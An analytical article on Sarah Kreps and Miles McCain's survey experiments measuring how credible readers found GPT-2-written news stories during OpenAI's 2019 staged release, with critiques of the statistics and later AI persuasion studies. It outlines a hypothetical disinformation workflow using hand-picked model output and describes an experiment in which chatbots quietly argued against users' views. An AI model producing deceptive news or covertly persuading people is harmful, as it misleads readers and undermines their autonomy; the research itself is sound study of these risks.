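# Sarah Kreps, Miles McCain and the credibility tests behind OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

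## GPT-2, its staged release and the access given to outside researchers

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, an AI research organization in San Francisco, announced it in February 2019 but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive text in bulk. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published four versions between February and November of that year, from smallest to largest, with time between them to study the risks.

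Before it published the larger versions of GPT-2, OpenAI gave a few outside researchers access to them. Sarah Kreps, of the Department of Government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain used that access to study synthetic text, or text written by a language model. They showed survey respondents news stories written by GPT-2 and asked how credible the stories were. OpenAI cited their results when it released each of the two largest versions.

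### The model and its four releases

A user gives GPT-2 an opening text, the prompt, and the model continues it. OpenAI trained the model only to predict the next word from all the words before it, using the text of 8 million web pages. To keep the quality up, the company took only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The model follows the subject and style of its prompt. Given the first sentence of a newspaper report, it tends to continue the report with invented events.

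GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is more than ten times as many as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT. In *Better language models and their implications*, its announcement of February 14, 2019, OpenAI reported that it still took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on highly technical subjects. Some samples repeated themselves, and some described fires burning under water. Anyone who wanted convincing text therefore had reason to generate several samples and keep the best, and Kreps and McCain later tested both hand-picked stories and unselected ones.

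In the announcement, OpenAI listed the malicious uses it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. It worried that language models would make these cheaper and easier to produce at scale. It therefore published a much smaller version, with a technical paper and the code for drawing samples, and withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions' weights (parameter values). OpenAI wrote that it was not sure the decision was right and acknowledged that some other groups could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications.

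In its February announcement, OpenAI set no dates for publishing the rest and promised only a further public discussion in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), presents the February publication as the first step of a staged process.

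| 2019 | Version | Size in OpenAI's early posts | Also published |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 117M | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355M | 345M | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774M | 762M | First version of the report, a template legal agreement |
| November | 1.5B | 1.5B | Expanded report, a stronger detector |

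The two sets of sizes describe the same models. OpenAI later explained in the notes to its published code that its original parameter counts were wrong. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) dates the last release to Tuesday, November 5. That is a little under nine months after the first release, so the interval is given as eight months in some accounts and nine in others, including OpenAI's final post.

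When it released the 355M version, OpenAI said it had considered, among other factors, how easily each size produced coherent text, what part humans played in producing it, and how soon other groups were likely to publish something similar. It judged 355M riskier than the smallest version but substantially less risky than 1.5B. OpenAI could assess some of these factors itself, but testing whether people found a larger version's stories more believable required an experiment with readers.

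### The partners and the agreement

The May update also announced that OpenAI was sharing the 774M and 1.5B versions with partners in AI and security research. By August it had four partners. Cornell was studying how susceptible people are to disinformation from language models, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was examining how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing inputs to expose the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's output after the model was trained further on specialized text.

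McCain's affiliation differs between documents. In its August post on the 774M release, OpenAI described both researchers as "at Cornell". The November version of the report lists McCain under an organization called Politiwatch, and the 2020 journal article lists him under Stanford University. Both publications list only Kreps under Cornell.

OpenAI gave partners the model itself under a non-commercial legal agreement, let them draw samples through a secure interface, or did both. Solaiman and colleagues summarize the agreement in Appendix A of the report. A partner could use the model only for internal research, and only for the approved uses listed in an exhibit to its contract. It could not pass the model to anyone else, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission. It paid no royalty, but had to send OpenAI an update on its research every four weeks and a written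 report at the end of the evaluation period.

The terms on publication were stricter. The partner had to send OpenAI its manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. On paper, this protects a researcher whose results are merely embarrassing. It gives less protection to someone who studies misuse, because a paper on how well GPT-2 deceives readers, or on how to make it do so, is inherently a safety matter. The summary does not define safety grounds or mention anyone outside OpenAI who would decide whether they applied.

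The partner bore most of the legal risk, since its liability was unlimited while OpenAI's was "significantly limited". The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period, or earlier if a serious breach was not corrected within 30 days of written notice. Either side could also end it on 30 days' notice, and the summary includes no requirement to give a reason.

All of this comes from a general summary of OpenAI's agreements with various partners, and the contract that Cornell signed may have differed in its details. Solaiman and colleagues write that each agreement took detailed negotiation, and they concluded from the experience that no standard approach to sharing models was possible.

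### What Kreps and McCain contributed

The August version of the report lists eight authors, seven from OpenAI and one from Harvard. Kreps and McCain are not among them, although it cites their first survey results and thanks them for feedback in the acknowledgments. The November version names them as authors, along with three researchers from Middlebury, and includes their study as Appendix E, "Perceived Credibility of GPT-2 Synthesized News Articles," dated October 2019.

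McCain says he and Kreps wrote the report's section on human perception and detection. He could mean Appendix E or the shorter passage on human detection in the body of the report, which refers to them in the third person. Either way, by November Kreps and McCain had both supplied evidence that OpenAI cited for its decision and co-authored the report explaining it.

For the Appendix E study, OpenAI generated the stories with its own model, which the study was testing, producing 300 from each of the three larger versions. Kreps and McCain ran the surveys, analyzed the answers and wrote the program that cleaned the stories. They published that program and the survey software as open source, so outsiders could check how they had treated the text.

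*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, by Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), appeared online in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* on November 20, 2020, a year after the last GPT-2 release. They disclose that the research was paid for from Kreps's personal research funds and that OpenAI provided early access to GPT-2 in kind, under a non-disclosure agreement. The Appendix A summary does not mention that agreement. Kreps and McCain otherwise declare no relationships with interested parties. The third author, Miles Brundage, was an OpenAI employee and the second author of OpenAI's report. He had also helped to write the February announcement and the May update that introduced the partnerships.

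The researchers depended on OpenAI for access but not for money, and the journal article had an author with a stake in the release policy. Appendix E names only Kreps and McCain, so its authorship is more independent than the journal article's, though its materials are not. The later article has the advantage that its data and code are in a public archive at Harvard. Since November 2019, anyone has been able to download all four versions of GPT-2 and generate new stories to test.

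### Who should choose the testers

OpenAI's reasons for controlling access followed from its reasons for withholding the model. Solaiman and colleagues write that they wanted to prevent premature publication while still letting other researchers contribute to the analysis of risks. Each additional partner raised the chance that a hack or a leak would make the model public, and a leak of the 1.5B version would have ended the staged release at once. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that negotiating separately with each partner did not scale well. They suggested a system that would vet researchers once and then give them several models on the same terms, as happens with genomic data. They also warned against letting private sharing do excessive harm to researchers with little computing power.

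These reasons explain the limits on use and transfer better than they explain the control over publication, since publishing survey results cannot reveal a model's weights. A paper can still describe a method of misuse, and the safety review makes most sense as a guard against that.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long Stanford University report, discussed GPT-2's release in considering how outsiders should audit such models. ("Foundation model" is Stanford's term for a large model that others adapt to many uses.) The report recommended auditing models during a staged release. It objected to letting the developer pick the auditors, because the developer could then be accused of favoritism, selective distribution and manipulating how the public sees its product. It also mentioned a perception that auditors could lose their early access if they shared unflattering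 outputs. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors make sure that people from a range of disciplines and sectors got access. The acknowledgments thank Kreps and several dozen others for feedback.

The terms in Appendix A make the worry in the Stanford passage reasonable, though the passage contains no accusation that OpenAI punished anyone. OpenAI chose the partners, read their manuscripts and could end the arrangement on a month's notice. A researcher who hoped to study the next model had a further reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI.

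The partners' published work gives no sign that OpenAI suppressed bad news. Kreps and McCain's first results appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* before the 774M release, and OpenAI's August post listed them among findings that made it more cautious about releasing language models. The Middlebury researchers reported that GPT-2, after further training on extremist writings, produced text consistent with those ideologies, and OpenAI published their study in full. It is also hard to say which result from Cornell would have been unflattering, since high credibility scores supported OpenAI's decision to withhold the model and low ones would have supported releasing it. Still, published work is weak evidence here because it excludes any paper that OpenAI refused to approve or that a researcher decided not to write.

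If a neutral board had chosen the testers instead of OpenAI, part of the problem would have gone away, because Kreps and McCain could have published without worrying about whether they would be invited again. But the Stanford proposal was about access, and it did not settle who would review manuscripts or bear the liability. A board that wanted a wide range of auditors would probably also have admitted more of them, increasing the leak risk that Solaiman and colleagues had described.

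Later work on auditing raises the same concern. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) urged governments to consider mandatory audits, partly because developers might otherwise admit only favored auditors, who would be less likely to expose embarrassing failures. Interviews with people who audit AI systems for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) identified legal action under privacy and anti-hacking laws as one of the threats to external auditors. Meanwhile, testing by outsiders before a general release has become common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes work with trusted third-party testers as one stage that many models go through, and it counts seven developers that disclose their stages.

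## Whether readers believed hand-picked GPT-2 news stories

Kreps and McCain's first test used the 355M version of GPT-2, which was already public, so they did not need access from OpenAI. The results appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article that Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. Kreps and McCain then extended the test to the two larger versions and ran a bigger experiment on immigration news. Each time, someone first picked out the most convincing stories, so the results show how well GPT-2 did when a person selected its output.

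### The test on the public version

Kreps and McCain imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person would write the opening of a false news story, containing the key lie, and GPT-2 would add quotations and background to make it look real. The exact content of what GPT-2 wrote would hardly matter, as long as it stayed on topic and sounded trustworthy.

To imitate this, they took the first two paragraphs of a May 2019 New York Times article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, the Wise Honest. GPT-2 generated 20 continuations, and Kreps and McCain kept the three they found most convincing. In an online survey, about 500 people then read the two paragraphs followed by either one of these continuations or the rest of the real article. The researchers chose the Times for its staid style, and North Korea because Americans dislike it steadily but worry about it only at times.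 In 2018, 51% named it as their country's greatest enemy, compared with 15% in 2019.

Respondents rated the story they had read as very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible. Among readers of the real Times article, 83% rated it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible synthetic story and 58% for the least credible. With about 125 readers per story, the 11-point gap between the real article and the most credible synthetic story has a margin of error of about 10 points. Readers probably did find the real article more credible, but the size of the difference is uncertain. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the least credible synthetic story.

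The 355M stories are rougher than these scores suggest. The journal article's *Appendix* (2020) reprints them in full. In one, an ambassador speaks of North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations." Another calls the California congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee." The third gives DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Kreps and colleagues cite the errors about Lieu and the DPRK as examples of what led them to reject a story, yet both errors are in stories that respondents read. The selection was therefore looser than they describe, but most readers of each story still rated it credible.

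The scores also partly reflect the Times's own reporting. Every synthetic story began with about 90 words of it, describing a real event, so anyone who remembered the seizure had a good reason to call the story credible. In the campaign that Kreps and McCain imagined, the opening would be false. They did not test a false opening, so the results do not show that GPT-2's text can make people believe one. They also did not compare GPT-2's stories with fake news written by people, which a campaign would otherwise use.

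Kreps and McCain defended the hand-picking by arguing that a real campaign would also have to filter out nonsense. That is reasonable, but it is in tension with their conclusion that "large-scale synthesized disinformation is now possible." Someone had to read 20 texts to get three usable ones. This may well be quicker than writing three stories, but the work still grows with the number of stories.

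### Stories from the two larger versions

The 774M and 1.5B tests did require OpenAI's cooperation. Kreps and McCain used four stories from each version and showed each to about 100 people. Two of the four continued only the first sentence of the Times article, and two continued a longer opening. Kreps and colleagues call the longer opening a two-sentence prompt, but the stories in the *Appendix* show it was the same two paragraphs as before, which contain three sentences.

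The researchers wanted to represent a malicious actor with time to spare and a reasonable command of English, so they discarded stories that had grammatical or spelling mistakes, gave named people the wrong titles or affiliations, or tended to stray from the subject. It is unclear how many stories they chose from, because Solaiman and colleagues give 20 outputs per version in one footnote and 25 in another.

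| Version | Hand-picked stories | Respondents in the survey | Credible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 3, all from the longer prompt | 501 | About 66% |
| 774M | 4, two from each prompt | 507 | About 75% |
| 1.5B | 4, two from each prompt | 504 | About 75% |

Solaiman and colleagues describe the 774M and 1.5B stories as statistically similar to the Times at around 75%, which is hard to reconcile with the Times article's 83% in the first survey. Kreps and colleagues list only four synthetic stories for each later survey, which would have required 400 people at 100 readers per story. About 500 took part each time, so a fifth group probably read the Times article again.

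If the figure of around 75% covers the Times as well, the real article lost about 8 points between surveys while the synthetic stories gained about 9. Almost half of the gap would then have closed because readers rated the real article lower. With groups this small, a drop of 8 points could be due to chance. With 100 readers per story, two stories must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the surveys could miss many real differences, and "statistically similar" doesn't establish that readers found the stories equally credible.

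Another weakness of the comparison between versions is that different people rated each version on different dates. In the text of the *Appendix*, Kreps and colleagues date the 774M survey to September 9, 2019, but a table there lists August 10. The August date is more plausible because OpenAI published the 774M results that month.

One 774M story scored higher than both the real article and the 1.5B stories. OpenAI's August report of this result gave the impression that the version it was releasing might sometimes write better than the one it was still withholding. In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues added a corrective footnote saying that such results occur with some probability, but that follow-up work had found 1.5B generally superior. The follow-up used unselected stories, which are a better basis for comparing versions because picking the best few outputs hides how often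 a model writes badly. Also, when eight hand-picked stories all score close to the Times, one can easily come out ahead by luck.

### Immigration news and the effect of a warning

Kreps and colleagues based their second experiment on the caravans of Central American migrants traveling toward the United States border, a subject that, unlike the North Korean ship, divides Americans by party. In September 2019, 1,506 people each read one of nine texts. Three were originals from the Huffington Post on the left, the Associated Press in the center and Fox News on the right. Another three were synthetic versions, which the 1.5B model had continued from the first sentence of each original. The last three were the same synthetic versions with a warning above them.

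The selection was more systematic this time. Two people ranked 20 outputs on grammar, style, factual accuracy and coherence, and the researchers used the story with the best combined ranking. The selected stories still had obvious flaws. The continuation of the Fox article mentions law enforcement "inside NASA," and the continuation of the Associated Press article ends with Ukrainian President Poroshenko meeting someone shortly before Donald Trump "announced himself on the world stage."

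The texts were not labeled with the outlets' names, but readers recognized the politics. Kreps and colleagues wrote in a summary for the American Political Science Association that Democrats found the original Huffington Post article the most credible and Republicans the original Fox article. Democrats were less inclined than Republicans to believe the news in general and more skeptical of the synthetic stories. People with a college degree were also more skeptical of the synthetic stories than those without one, and people who read news online every day were more skeptical than those who read it less often.

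The warning told readers that the article might contain false or misleading information, possibly intended to make them angry, and mentioned AI-generated content at the end of a list of possible tricks. Its effect depended on the reader's party and the story:

- Republicans readily accepted the warning on the Huffington Post story, which did not suit their politics.
- Democrats also found the Huffington Post story less credible with the warning.
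- The warning made no difference to Democrats' view of the Fox story, which they hardly believed to begin with.

Women were almost 10% more likely than men to call a story credible despite the warning.

The warning mentioned both falsehood and AI, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A label that mentions only AI may have less effect, given the finding PsyPost reported in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*. Kreps and colleagues also put no warning on the original articles, so they could not test whether it would make people doubt true stories as much as false ones. The warning would be less useful if it did.

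### Credibility and detection

The respondents in these two experiments rated how credible a story was, but Kreps and colleagues never asked them whether a person or a machine had written it. Kreps and colleagues still conclude, in the abstract of the journal article, that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text." In the abstract of a September 2020 preprint, they had described the first experiment as a study of "human detection." They changed this to "human perceptions" in the published abstract, which is more accurate, but kept the conclusion about distinguishing AI text from human text.

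Credibility ratings are a poor measure of whether readers can detect machine-written text. About 17% of the people who read the real Times article in the first survey did not find it credible, and there is no reason to think they believed a machine wrote it. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain wrote that readers could identify grammatical and factual errors in synthetic text but still conclude that it was authentic and believable. Even if credibility is accepted as a measure of detection, the 355M results do not fit the abstract's conclusion, because that model's stories scored 17 points below the Times article.

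Solaiman and colleagues describe two experiments that provide better evidence, because people in them had to tell synthetic text from human writing. Gehrmann and colleagues found that untrained people detected synthetic text with 54% accuracy, close to guessing, and that a tool for highlighting unexpected words raised this to 72%. Ippolito and colleagues found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, did about as well as chance, while university students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better. The abstract's conclusion is therefore roughly right about untrained readers in 2019, though its own experiments don't show this, and it is wrong about people who have had some practice or help.

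The poor performance of Mechanical Turk workers matters here because Kreps and McCain also recruited respondents for the North Korea surveys there. In the November report, they argued that their sample for the follow-up study was better educated than the population and so might be better at spotting errors, in which case the general public would find GPT-2 more credible than the results suggest. The North Korea samples were also well educated, with more than half of respondents holding a college degree. The immigration experiment gives the argument some support, since graduates were more skeptical. But people paid by the task have a reason to hurry, and someone who skims will give the real and synthetic stories similar ratings, which makes GPT-2 look closer to the Times than it would to a careful reader. The North Korea survey included a question to catch inattentive respondents, but that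 does not show how closely the others read the story.

For OpenAI's decision, measuring whether readers found the stories credible was arguably more useful than measuring whether they could tell that a machine had written them. A disinformation campaign can work even if readers are able to identify machine writing, as long as they don't reject the story, and in 2019 few readers had any reason to ask whether a machine had written the news. The story must also have some effect on the people who believe it.

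### Whether the stories changed opinions

After reading about the caravans, respondents said whether they wanted more or less immigration and whether they favored building more wall along the Mexican border. Kreps and colleagues found that no set of stories changed attitudes toward immigration. Stories that suited readers' politics did not strengthen their views, and stories from the other side did not provoke a backlash. Republicans strongly supported the wall and Democrats opposed it, whatever they had read. Kreps and colleagues concluded that a story can seem credible without persuading readers, at least on the topics they studied.

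Everyone in the experiment read an article about a caravan, so their opinions could not be compared with those of people who had read nothing. The experiment could show only whether it mattered which article people read, and apparently it did not. It was also fairly small for this purpose, with about 167 readers per text. That was enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two texts (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions in a group are spread). Among Republicans alone, there were fewer than 50 readers per text.

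Kreps and McCain warned against taking much comfort from such results. In their Brookings article, they argued that Russia's 2016 campaign had aimed to entrench opinions and deepen divisions rather than change minds. Partisans' views did not harden in the immigration experiment, which counts somewhat against this worry, but reading one news story is a weak test of what months of exposure might do.

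Newer experiments have found that AI can change political opinions substantially, at least in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain chatted by text with a persuader about a policy, typically for 14 minutes. In the paper's first study, AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political subject. Competitive debaters moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament and had paid preparation and cash bonuses. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

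Part of the AI's advantage came from writing more, an average of 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points, so short messages can persuade too.

A chatbot might succeed where a GPT-2 article failed for several reasons. The chatbot was instructed to persuade and could answer each person's objections. GPT-2 only continued a news story, and Kreps and McCain noted in 2019 that it could not easily be configured to argue for a particular view. The newer experiments also used far more capable systems. Because the format, purpose and model all changed together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

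The subject may also matter. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, partly because few Americans have firm opinions on it. They cite earlier research in which messages clearly shifted an attitude on immigration only when tailored to the individual, while even random messages shifted opinion on basic income.

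Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid, openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots quietly argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The quiet persuasion had less effect partly because 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

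A news article read in passing is more like the quiet persuasion than the open conversation, because it is brief and cannot respond to the reader. The 2019 immigration experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the open conversation's. To detect one as small as the quiet persuasion's, a simple comparison of two texts would have needed more than 13,000 readers per text.

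## Whether larger models wrote more credible stories without human selection

In October 2019 Kreps and McCain ran another test, comparing stories from the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models without human selection. OpenAI cited the average scores when it released 1.5B less than three weeks later. In their report, Solaiman and colleagues took the results as a sign of "diminishing returns to larger models", because credibility rose clearly from 355M to 774M but only slightly from 774M to 1.5B. The journal article, published a year later, gives a much higher average for 355M, which leaves almost no increase from 355M to 774M.

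### How the test worked

The 300 stories that OpenAI generated with each version all began with the first sentence of the Times article about the North Korean cargo ship. Kreps and McCain ran them through StoryCleaner, their cleaning program, whose full code Kreps and colleagues print in the *Appendix*. StoryCleaner goes through a story line by line, where a line is usually a paragraph, and deletes:

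- short lines that contain the word "advertisement";
- any line that contains "newsletter," "sign up" or "subscribe";
- everything after the marker that GPT-2 produces at the end of a document;
- the last line, unless it ends in a period, an exclamation mark or a quotation mark.

These rules remove debris that GPT-2 had learned to imitate from web pages, but they don't depend on a story's content. They are also crude, because StoryCleaner deleted the whole closing paragraph if the story stopped in the middle of a sentence or ended with a question mark. But it never rejected a story, so the bad ones stayed in the test, as they would in a disinformation campaign that published everything automatically.

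Kreps and McCain randomly chose 200 of the 300 stories from each version. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read one story on October 16 or 17. The 355M version had 203 readers, the 774M version had 199 and the 1.5B version had 207. Each person opened the story in a new browser tab with an access key, then returned to the survey. Almost everyone read a different story, so the averages cover the range of what each version wrote. But because most stories had only one reader, a low score could reflect either a bad story or a harsh reader, and there is no way to tell which.

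The three groups answered within two days of each other, which makes them easier to compare than the groups in the summer surveys. They were also similar in age, sex and party, but the share with a college degree rose from 58% in the 355M group to 64% in the 1.5B group. Graduates had been more skeptical of synthetic stories in the immigration experiment, so the difference may have lowered the largest version's score a little.

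Participants in the October test did not read a real news article, so the test did not measure how far the unselected stories fell short of the Times. Kreps and McCain drew a conclusion about disinformation "related to U.S. foreign policy," but all 600 stories continued the same sentence and so covered only one event. They also did not report the sampling settings, which control how freely GPT-2 departs from the most likely next word and can considerably change the quality of its text.

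### The credibility index

Respondents rated how believable, how accurate and how clear their story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings, which gives a total between 3 and 12, and rescaled it to run from 1 to 10. Both ranges span nine points, so a linear rescaling simply subtracts 2:

credibility index = believable + accurate + clear − 2

A reader who rated the story "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear (3 on each question) gave it an index of 7. Three ratings of "not very" (2) gave an index of 4. The 2019 average for 1.5B was 6.91, which corresponds to ratings just below "somewhat". The 2019 average for 355M was 6.07, which corresponds to ratings of about 2.7.

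The accuracy rating is hard to interpret because GPT-2 had invented most of the events and few readers could have checked them. Many probably judged accuracy by whether the story sounded plausible, which is close to judging whether it was believable. The three ratings tended to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement with a maximum of 1, was between 0.80 and 0.84 in the *Appendix*. It was above 0.85 in the article, perhaps because that calculation included a fourth question about overall credibility.

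That fourth question was the same one respondents had answered in the summer surveys, but in Appendix E Kreps and McCain reported only the index for the October test. The index averages can't be compared with the credible share of about 75% for the hand-picked 774M and 1.5B stories.

### Readers who noticed the errors

When asked why they found the story credible or not, many survey respondents said they could not follow a logical thread through it. One reader of a 355M story objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. A reader of a 774M story noticed its claim that the United States was not on the UN Security Council, and another wrote that the story "contradicted itself many times."

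Other readers gave reasons that had little to do with the text. One person wrote about a 355M story, "I went with my gut feelings, which said it was." Several referred to Donald Trump, then president, whose foreign policy seemed to them so erratic that almost any report about it could be true. One reader found a 1.5B story credible because it was not sensationalist and fitted North Korea's usual behavior. Quotations and named officials also impressed people, though GPT-2 can easily invent both.

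Solaiman and colleagues write that many participants explained away inaccuracies: they noticed an error or a lack of sources but still rated the story by how plausible it was. They argue that this explains the small differences between versions, because the larger versions improved mainly in accuracy, while readers cared more about believability, which changed less. The explanation is sensible, but Appendix E gives no separate averages for the three ratings and only some of the written answers, so outsiders cannot tell from it how common the behavior was.

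Some respondents suspected "fake news," but Kreps and McCain found none who indicated that the story had no human author. This suggests that readers in 2019 did not readily think of machine authorship, even when the text made little sense. Because the survey never raised the possibility, the finding is weaker evidence that readers could not have recognized machine-written text.

### Two different averages for 355M

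Kreps and McCain published the results of the October test twice, with these averages:

| Version | Appendix E, 2019 | Journal article, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 6.65 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 6.93 |
| Rise from 355M to 774M | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Rise from 774M to 1.5B | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Between the 2019 and 2020 figures, the averages for the two larger versions barely changed, but the average for 355M rose by 0.58. Each step in size roughly doubles the number of parameters. The first doubling raised credibility more than three times as much as the second in the 2019 figures, but only a third as much in the 2020 figures. If the later averages are right, they don't support the claim of diminishing returns.

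Kreps and colleagues do not explain the change in the article's published notes or mention it in the part of the *Appendix* that covers this experiment. They may have corrected a mistake, excluded some respondents or introduced a new error. The data and code in the article's Harvard archive should let anyone recalculate the average from the individual answers.

In the abstract of the September 2020 preprint, Kreps and colleagues said they wanted to learn whether improvements in processing brought "commensurate increases in credibility." The published abstract says only that the experiment examined how credibility was distributed across model sizes. Neither abstract reports a finding about size.

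The *Appendix* also reports a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of scores instead of the averages. The test measures the largest gap between two versions in the share of readers who gave a particular score or less. Between 774M and 1.5B, that gap was 5 percentage points, well within what chance would produce. It was 61 points between 355M and 774M and 64 points between 355M and 1.5B, both far too large to be chance. By this test, 355M was still clearly different from the larger versions in 2020.

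A difference of 61 percentage points is impossible with averages only 0.07 apart, if the difference and the averages come from the same ten-point index. When scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the gap between two averages equals the sum of the differences in the share of ratings above each score from 1 to 9. One of those nine differences is 0.61 in favor of 774M. The largest difference in the other direction was 0.055, so the other eight could cancel at most 0.44, leaving the averages at least 0.17 apart.

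The 2019 averages satisfy that condition, which is some reason to prefer them, but they do so only narrowly. Because the averages are 0.65 apart, almost the entire difference between the two versions would have to fall at a single score, which would be strange when 400 people rated 400 different stories. The test may have used scores coded in another way, or the table may contain a mistake. This evidence is too doubtful to settle which average for 355M is correct.

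### What the test could detect

The comparison between 774M and 1.5B does not depend on the disputed figure, and it mattered more in November 2019, when 774M was already public. Kreps and McCain wrote in Appendix E that the difference in credibility was not statistically significant and that 1.5B therefore had no significantly higher capability for misuse. They also supposed that the difference would become significant with more respondents, which would happen only if 1.5B really was more credible.

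The confidence intervals in the journal article imply that 1.5B's stories scored about 0.21 higher than 774M's, with a 95% range from roughly −0.17 to 0.59. The result is therefore consistent with either a slight drop in credibility from the second doubling in size or a gain nearly as large as the 0.65 reported for the first in 2019. Readers' scores varied so much that a study would need more than 1,300 people per version, over six times as many as took part, to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.21.

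If scores for 355M varied about as much as the rest, the same range roughly indicates how reliable the other comparisons are. A rise of 0.65 from 355M to 774M would be clearly significant. With the 2020 averages, no two versions would differ significantly, and even the rise of 0.28 from 355M to 1.5B could be due to chance.

Even the 2019 averages are weak evidence of diminishing returns. The two rises differ by 0.46, with a 95% range of about −0.2 to 1.1, which includes zero. The test was therefore too small to show that the second doubling helped less than the first, even though only the first rise was statistically significant.

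Solaiman and colleagues add that 1.5B's advantage lay mostly in its best stories and less in its average. But only 38 readers gave a 1.5B story a 9 or the maximum score of 10, compared with 28 for 774M, with both totals split evenly between the two scores. Chance could easily produce that difference. Since each story had one reader, the extra high scores could also reflect a few more generous readers in the 1.5B group.

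OpenAI's work on automatic detection also suggests that size mattered. A simple classifier based only on words and word pairs distinguished GPT-2's unrestricted output from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the 1.5B version. When OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, accuracy was 97% for the smallest version and 93% for the largest. By this measure, the larger model's text was closer to human writing, though how much closer depended on the sampling settings. But a program's accuracy is a poor guide to a reader's, because OpenAI found that limiting the choice of words made synthetic text easier for programs to detect, while Ippolito and colleagues found that it made the text harder for people to detect.

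### Models larger than GPT-2

In the journal article, Kreps and colleagues predicted that much larger models were "unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more capable." No score on their index could have shown this to be wrong, because the index stops at 10 and the 1.5B model already averaged 6.93. The maximum score is less than one and a half times that average, whereas an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

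OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, six months before the article appeared. It has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as 1.5B. Writing for Brookings, Kreps and McCain called it "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-2." That is hard to reconcile with the article's forecast unless "powerful" refers to size and "capable" to the effect on readers. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that the increase in size had not brought the diminishing returns that many people, himself included, had expected, but he was discussing the model's general abilities, not the credibility of its news stories.

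Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3's news writing in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, by asking people whether short news articles came from a person or a machine. A program chose the synthetic articles to avoid hand-picking. People were right 76% of the time about a model with 125 million parameters and 52% of the time about the full GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. For three intermediate models close in size to the larger versions of GPT-2, accuracy was 61%, 68% and 62%, with no steady trend.

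People had considerably more trouble detecting text from the full GPT-3 than from any of those three sizes, but a comparison of the three alone would have suggested that size hardly mattered. Kreps and McCain measured credibility rather than detection, but their test covered a similarly narrow range of sizes, so it could not show that credibility had stopped rising. Detection also has a limit, because once readers are close to guessing, a better model can barely improve its score.

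More recent research has measured persuasion rather than credibility. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-turn political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models of widely varying sizes write 720 messages on 10 American political issues and tested the messages on nearly 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank sharply as size increased, and the leading models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

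Most of the larger models' advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and stayed on its subject. The best models already did both almost every time, so making them larger could improve little. GPT-2 was far from that point in 2019, when many readers could not follow its unselected stories. If size mainly makes short texts more coherent, Kreps and colleagues were right to expect a plateau, but the 1.5B model was too small to have reached it.

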